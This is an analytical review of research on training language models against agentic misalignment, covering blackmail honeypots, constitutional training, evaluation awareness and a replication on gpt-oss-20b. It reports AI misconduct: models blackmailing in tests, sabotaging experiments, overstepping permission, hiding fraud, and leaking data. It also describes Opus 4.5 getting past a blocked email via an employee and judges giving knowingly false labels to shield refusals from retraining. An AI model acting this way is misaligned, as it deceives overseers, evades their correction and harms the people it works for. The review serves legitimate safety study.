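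(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives zero for the advice data, but the researchers also call the rewriting of responses a 19-fold improvement on 19%, which implies about 1%.)

Other experiments started from a pretrained checkpoint. The researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents (discussions of the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems) and then on generic chat. The blackmail rate was 65% without the documents and 19% with them. These figures cover one scenario and a less finished model, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table.

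Finally, the researchers used an automated alignment assessment, in which one model tests another in many invented situations and a grader scores the transcripts for different kinds of misbehavior. They used it as the held-out evaluation for the models trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots.

### Experiment and temporality

Every model in the table began as the same Sonnet 4, which rules out confounding. The most useful comparison is between the full advice recipe and the version without rewritten responses. Both copies were trained on conversations about ethical dilemmas, so the copy with unrewritten responses serves much like a sham-training control. It still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than the untrained model. Unless the difference is due to chance, something in the rewritten responses caused the full recipe's fall to 1%, and neither further fine-tuning nor the subject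 of the conversations is enough to explain it.

Kutasov and colleagues believe the reasoning was the cause, and a model learns more from explanations of good behavior than from examples of it. But the rewriting may also have made the responses longer, clearer or more cautious. To separate these possibilities, they could train one copy of the model on responses rewritten only for clarity, and another on responses of the same length that recommend the right action without giving reasons.

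The document experiment has a weaker comparison because the baseline model was trained without the documents. A better baseline would be trained on the same number of documents about something else. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to show an AI with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries and stays calm in hard conversations. But they think any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

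Temporality is easy to establish. Training came before the final tests, and Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have learned about the scenario from public discussion. Newer models may have learned about it that way.

### Strength, dose-response and variation between runs

Kutasov and colleagues do not report training any recipe again with a new seed, so the size of the chance variation between runs is unknown. The earlier invented example, in which runs varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, gives a rough idea of what to expect from one run per arm:

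| Difference in the study | How often a useless change would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|
| 22% to 15% (declining the bait) | About 1 time in 3 |
| 15% to 3% (adding ethical reasons) | About 1 time in 10 |
| 22% to 3% (both together) | About 1 time in 100 |
| 19% to 1% (rewriting the advice) | About 1 time in 70 |

On this assumption, the modest benefit of training on refusals alone could easily be luck, but the larger effects probably are not. Two details suggest that runs vary by less than 5 points. First, the researchers cut the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, retrained some of the models and got similar results. Second, when they trained a model without rewriting users' questions, the rate was 2% instead of 1%. If the rewriting matters little, those two runs are nearly repeats of each other.

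The 3% figure may be too low because it comes from the best of several added instructions, eight of which are listed in the appendix. If none of the eight had helped, and results varied around 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest rate would have been about 8% on average. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 3%, although a new run with the same instruction might give a slightly higher rate.

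The results also show a dose-response gradient. Misbehavior fell from 3% to 1% when the researchers increased the scenarios with ethical reasons from about 30 million to 85 million tokens, and blackmail kept falling as they increased the constitutional documents up to 350 million tokens. However, the models with more documents also had more training in total, and the smaller document sets had a slightly different mix of content. The decline in blackmail could come from either of these differences as well as from the constitution.

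The gradient for the similar scenarios shows why a better score may mean little. The larger dataset nearly eliminated misbehavior on the honeypots, but neither dataset size reduced it in the held-out assessment.

### Specificity: training near the test and far from it

The model trained on advice did best in the held-out assessment's overall misaligned behavior category, with about 1/28 as much data as the larger set of scenarios. This is the study's best evidence that a recipe changed more than one kind of test result, which matters because safety training is supposed to affect misbehavior broadly. The models trained on scenarios close to the test seem to have learned mostly how to behave in such scenarios.

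Anthropic's commercial models fit this pattern. Of these, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between copies of Sonnet 4.

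The advice data may be closer to the honeypots than its form suggests. Before generating it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also used honeypot scores to judge many versions of their datasets. The honeypots were therefore not a fully independent test, even though they were unlike the training data.

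When Anthropic used a later version of the held-out assessment on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the conversations and graded them. If Claude also graded the version in this study, it might have favored the trained model's style, because that model was trained on advice responses that Claude had written and revised.

Hill considered which people were affected, and the comparable factor here is the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved substantially more when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, with everything else unchanged. Some of the model's good behavior therefore seems to depend on its playing the character that Anthropic trained. This matters because companies that build products on Claude may give the assistant another name.

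Training on documents did not fully remove this separation. Models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. A stronger test of the advice recipe would compare how much the AI's name affects the results before and after training. If only the AI called Claude improved, the average would make the benefit look broader than it is.

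The study gives less information about unwanted side effects. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers tracked results on the honeypots, questions about the constitution and the automated assessment, none of which measures ordinary ability. The better models showed more actively admirable behavior in the assessment, so they probably had not simply stopped acting, but negative controls such as mathematics scores would be more informative.

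### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

The researchers considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was mainly responsible. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the company's safety training was ordinary chat without software tools. A model placed in a dramatic email scenario might therefore continue it like a science fiction story in which an AI fights its shutdown.

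Several results make this plausible. The effect of the name suggests that the model behaves worse when it moves away from the Claude character. Stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehavior even though they were not specifically about blackmail. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some reinforcement learning tasks, honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though the users' requests were unchanged and the tools were useless for them. One would expect this if the original training had covered too narrow a range of settings.

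The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem, since alignment improved during it, even in the baseline model. But for this experiment they used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar run on alignment data in which misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. Such runs can test whether safety training rewarded blackmail, but they provide little evidence about whether training for programming or other abilities encouraged it. Testing that would require running the ability training with and without the suspected tasks.

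Models that knew more about the constitution also committed less blackmail. The researchers suggest that these models may have absorbed its values, but the amount of document training varied between models and could have separately raised knowledge and lowered blackmail. The researchers also admit that they do not fully understand why documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content.

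The claim coheres with the reward hacking study, in which misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks after safety training on chat, and with the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents about well-behaved AI improve behavior. Analogy contributes little evidence. People often apply a principle more widely when they understand the reasons for it, and the researchers sensibly drew ideas from human psychology when they wrote the stories. But it is just as easy to think of people who can explain a principle and still break it.

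### Consistency and persistence

Results within Anthropic are fairly consistent. Advice, documents, stories and more varied reinforcement learning all reduced misbehavior, and the researchers found that combining them added to the benefit. But they mostly used two sizes of Claude model, and Anthropic supplied the constitution, the training software and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results and call for other laboratories to replicate the work.

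The closest thing to a replication gave a less favorable result. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, using synthetic documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Roger works at Anthropic, and the other two work at the research program MATS. On Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, two of their three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

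Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons helps. One constitution listed rules without reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. The choice of constitution made little difference to how the models behaved. This seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but loyalty to one country is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and the experiment did not include the advice dataset. They also ran this training only once for each constitution.

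The content of the constitutions could also explain the poor result. All three told the model to favor America, and in the blackmail example that Anthropic published, the AI's assigned goal is to serve American interests. If Khursheed and colleagues used the same goal in their tests, their training may have given the model an extra motive to misbehave. Their experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that every constitution would work, but only weak evidence against Anthropic's method.

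The two studies also examined later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on constitutional documents and then fine-tuned on different data. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout. This is good evidence that the improvement persists through training that also rewards harmlessness.

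Khursheed and colleagues instead rewarded models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models with constitutional training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without it. After 120 steps, the difference had nearly disappeared, so constitutional training had slowed the change but not prevented it. It had also made the models more likely to excuse their harmful answers. They argued that their rules did not apply in 92% of those answers, compared with 34% for the model without constitutional training.

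These findings are compatible because one team's later training supported the constitution and the other's opposed it. Most of a commercial model's later training tasks reward neither blackmail nor restraint, but some may accidentally reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to keep a model from learning reward hacking in such tasks.

### Whether the models recognized the tests

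*Teaching Claude Why* reports no measure of evaluation awareness for the trained copies of Sonnet 4. The formula for recognition gives the share of tests they would have to recognize for recognition alone to explain the results. This calculation assumes that training did not change how the model behaves when it believes a scenario, and that the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. For the average misbehavior rate to fall from 22% to 3%, the share of recognized tests would have to rise from zero to 86%. For a fall to 1%, it would have to reach 95%. If the model already recognized some tests before training, the final share would have to be higher.

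Training on thousands of similar scenarios could conceivably cause such a rise, because the scenarios repeat the typical features of a honeypot. A rise is less plausible with the advice data, in which users ask for help and nobody tempts the model. Recognition probably explains less of the benefit there, but this is inferred from the content of the data, not measured.

Whether a model recognizes a test does matter in these scenarios. Anthropic's original 2025 study found that the model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal signs of recognizing fake or suspicious content grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. Sonnet 4.5 is one of two models that Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, but it also received much other training, and Anthropic did not publish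 a comparison with a copy trained without the scenarios.

The best direct evidence also comes from Sonnet 4.5. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers found internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the blackmail emails. They switched off these patterns and ran the scenario again. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

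So Sonnet 4.5's perfect record depended partly on recognizing that the scenario was artificial. But it still declined about 93% of the time with the patterns switched off, which suggests that recognition was not the only reason. As with the similar experiment on Opus 4.6, the intervention may have missed some signs of recognition or disrupted more than recognition. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group, could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained some of Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this awareness was probably not the main reason for the model's improvement.

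Anthropic once declined to rely on these tests. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* withholds full results for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model so often said that it was being tested. It reports an almost perfect rate of good behavior, with a handful of bad cases that may have come from misunderstanding the scenario. The shorter account of *Teaching Claude Why* later stated that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score, meaning that none ever committed blackmail. Both statements can be true if the bad cases did not involve blackmail, but the later one does not mention that Anthropic had distrusted the test.

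Switching off the recognition patterns in copies of Sonnet 4 trained with and without the advice data would help show how much of that recipe's benefit depends on recognition.

### Newer models and new scenarios

By 2026, the original scenarios had become too easy to be informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, and found no harmful action in 48 attempts. The result is not specific to Claude, since the GPT and Grok models also scored zero and, as far as anyone knows, their developers do not use Anthropic's recipe. The paper suggests that the scenarios have been public for so long that every company's training now covers them, and that a real test would need harder and less familiar ones. With only 12 attempts per model, the test could also have missed a model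 that acts harmfully 20% of the time.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures instead. In one of their simulations, an AI lab tells the model to run an experiment that it has objected to on ethical grounds. In another, the founder of a failed startup wants help hiding a payment to himself from investors. In the last of these, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result. Each Claude model went through each scenario 20 times:

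| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Altered records to hide fraud | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The lack of secret sabotage in 100 runs is encouraging, especially since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20. But Lynch and colleagues built this scenario largely by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they caution against ranking models by the results. A model's low rate may only mean that they had not found the version most likely to make it sabotage the experiment. Comparing models from different companies also cannot isolate the effect of Anthropic's training.

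Such counts miss some failures. In a simulated Anthropic office, Opus 4.5 tried to send evidence of the misleading safety result to outside auditors after the company's leadership told it to drop the matter. When a filter blocked the email, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, described how she could make it public, and helped her word a post to look like an innocent question.

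#### Knowingly false labels

Another experiment in the same report is more directly relevant to deception. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts and asked them to judge whether the AI in each had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in all 18, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one condition, the researchers added to the prompt that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. In another, they wrote instead that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used this way.

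| Judge | Wrong when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong when the incorrect label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |

The transcripts and the correct answers were identical in both conditions, so the stated use of the label caused the difference. Some judges acknowledged in their reasoning that the correct label was "non-compliant" before giving the other label. A clearer rubric greatly reduced the errors. When the judges could decline to label, most Claude models usually did so, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 27%.

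GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong far less often in the first condition (11% and 1%). The researchers chose Claude's refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the other companies' models may have had less reason to protect those refusals.

Anthropic's training is a plausible cause of these labels, since a model that has learned reasons for ethical behavior may also use them to justify a false label. But the evidence for this comes only from a comparison between companies and from transcripts selected for the purpose. A forked run could test the explanation by giving the same labeling task to copies of a model trained with and without the advice data and the constitutional documents. The labels do show that a model can have a perfect record on blackmail and still mislead its developer when it disapproves of the developer's plans.

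### Verdicts on the four claims

For the recipes with large effects, the training almost certainly lowered the misbehavior score. The copies of Sonnet 4 trained on ethical reasons or on rewritten advice misbehaved much less on the three honeypots than the original did.

**The recipe probably lowers the score on average** for Claude models of similar size, because related datasets gave similar results when the researchers trained new copies. No one has measured how much one run differs from another. Five runs of the advice recipe and five of the version without rewritten responses would probably settle the matter. Anthropic should be able to afford them, since each run uses only 3 million tokens of training data.

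The claim that the training reduced the tendency to misbehave has moderate support for the advice recipe, because that recipe also did best in the held-out assessment, but little support for training on scenarios close to the honeypots. The main remaining rival explanations are that the models recognized the tests and that the grader prefers Claude's style. The claim that the training reduced a tendency to deceive has even weaker support. Khursheed and colleagues measured lying directly in gpt-oss-20b and found that it fell after training on constitutional documents and fine-tuning, but returned almost to its original level after the last stage of constitutional training. A natural next step would be to run an equivalent test on the Sonnet 4 copies.

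**Misbehavior is lower in deployment and in other models.** The study cannot establish this claim. When Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios in 2025, it had seen no such behavior in real deployment, so there was no known rate for the new training to reduce. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic checked that model in a pilot among its own staff and in simulations it believed the model could not tell from real use, and the results looked good, but neither check compared copies of the model with and without the training.

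At least one serious failure has also occurred in the real world. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems because it had argued itself into believing they were simulated. Suspecting that a scenario was fake made Claude behave better in the blackmail tests, but in this incident it helped the model justify doing harm. The only attempt to closely replicate the method on other companies' models did not reproduce the benefit. Anthropic had reason to adopt the advice data, which were cheap and improved every misbehavior score it published for them, but trusting a model with less supervision would require evidence from situations the model believes are real.
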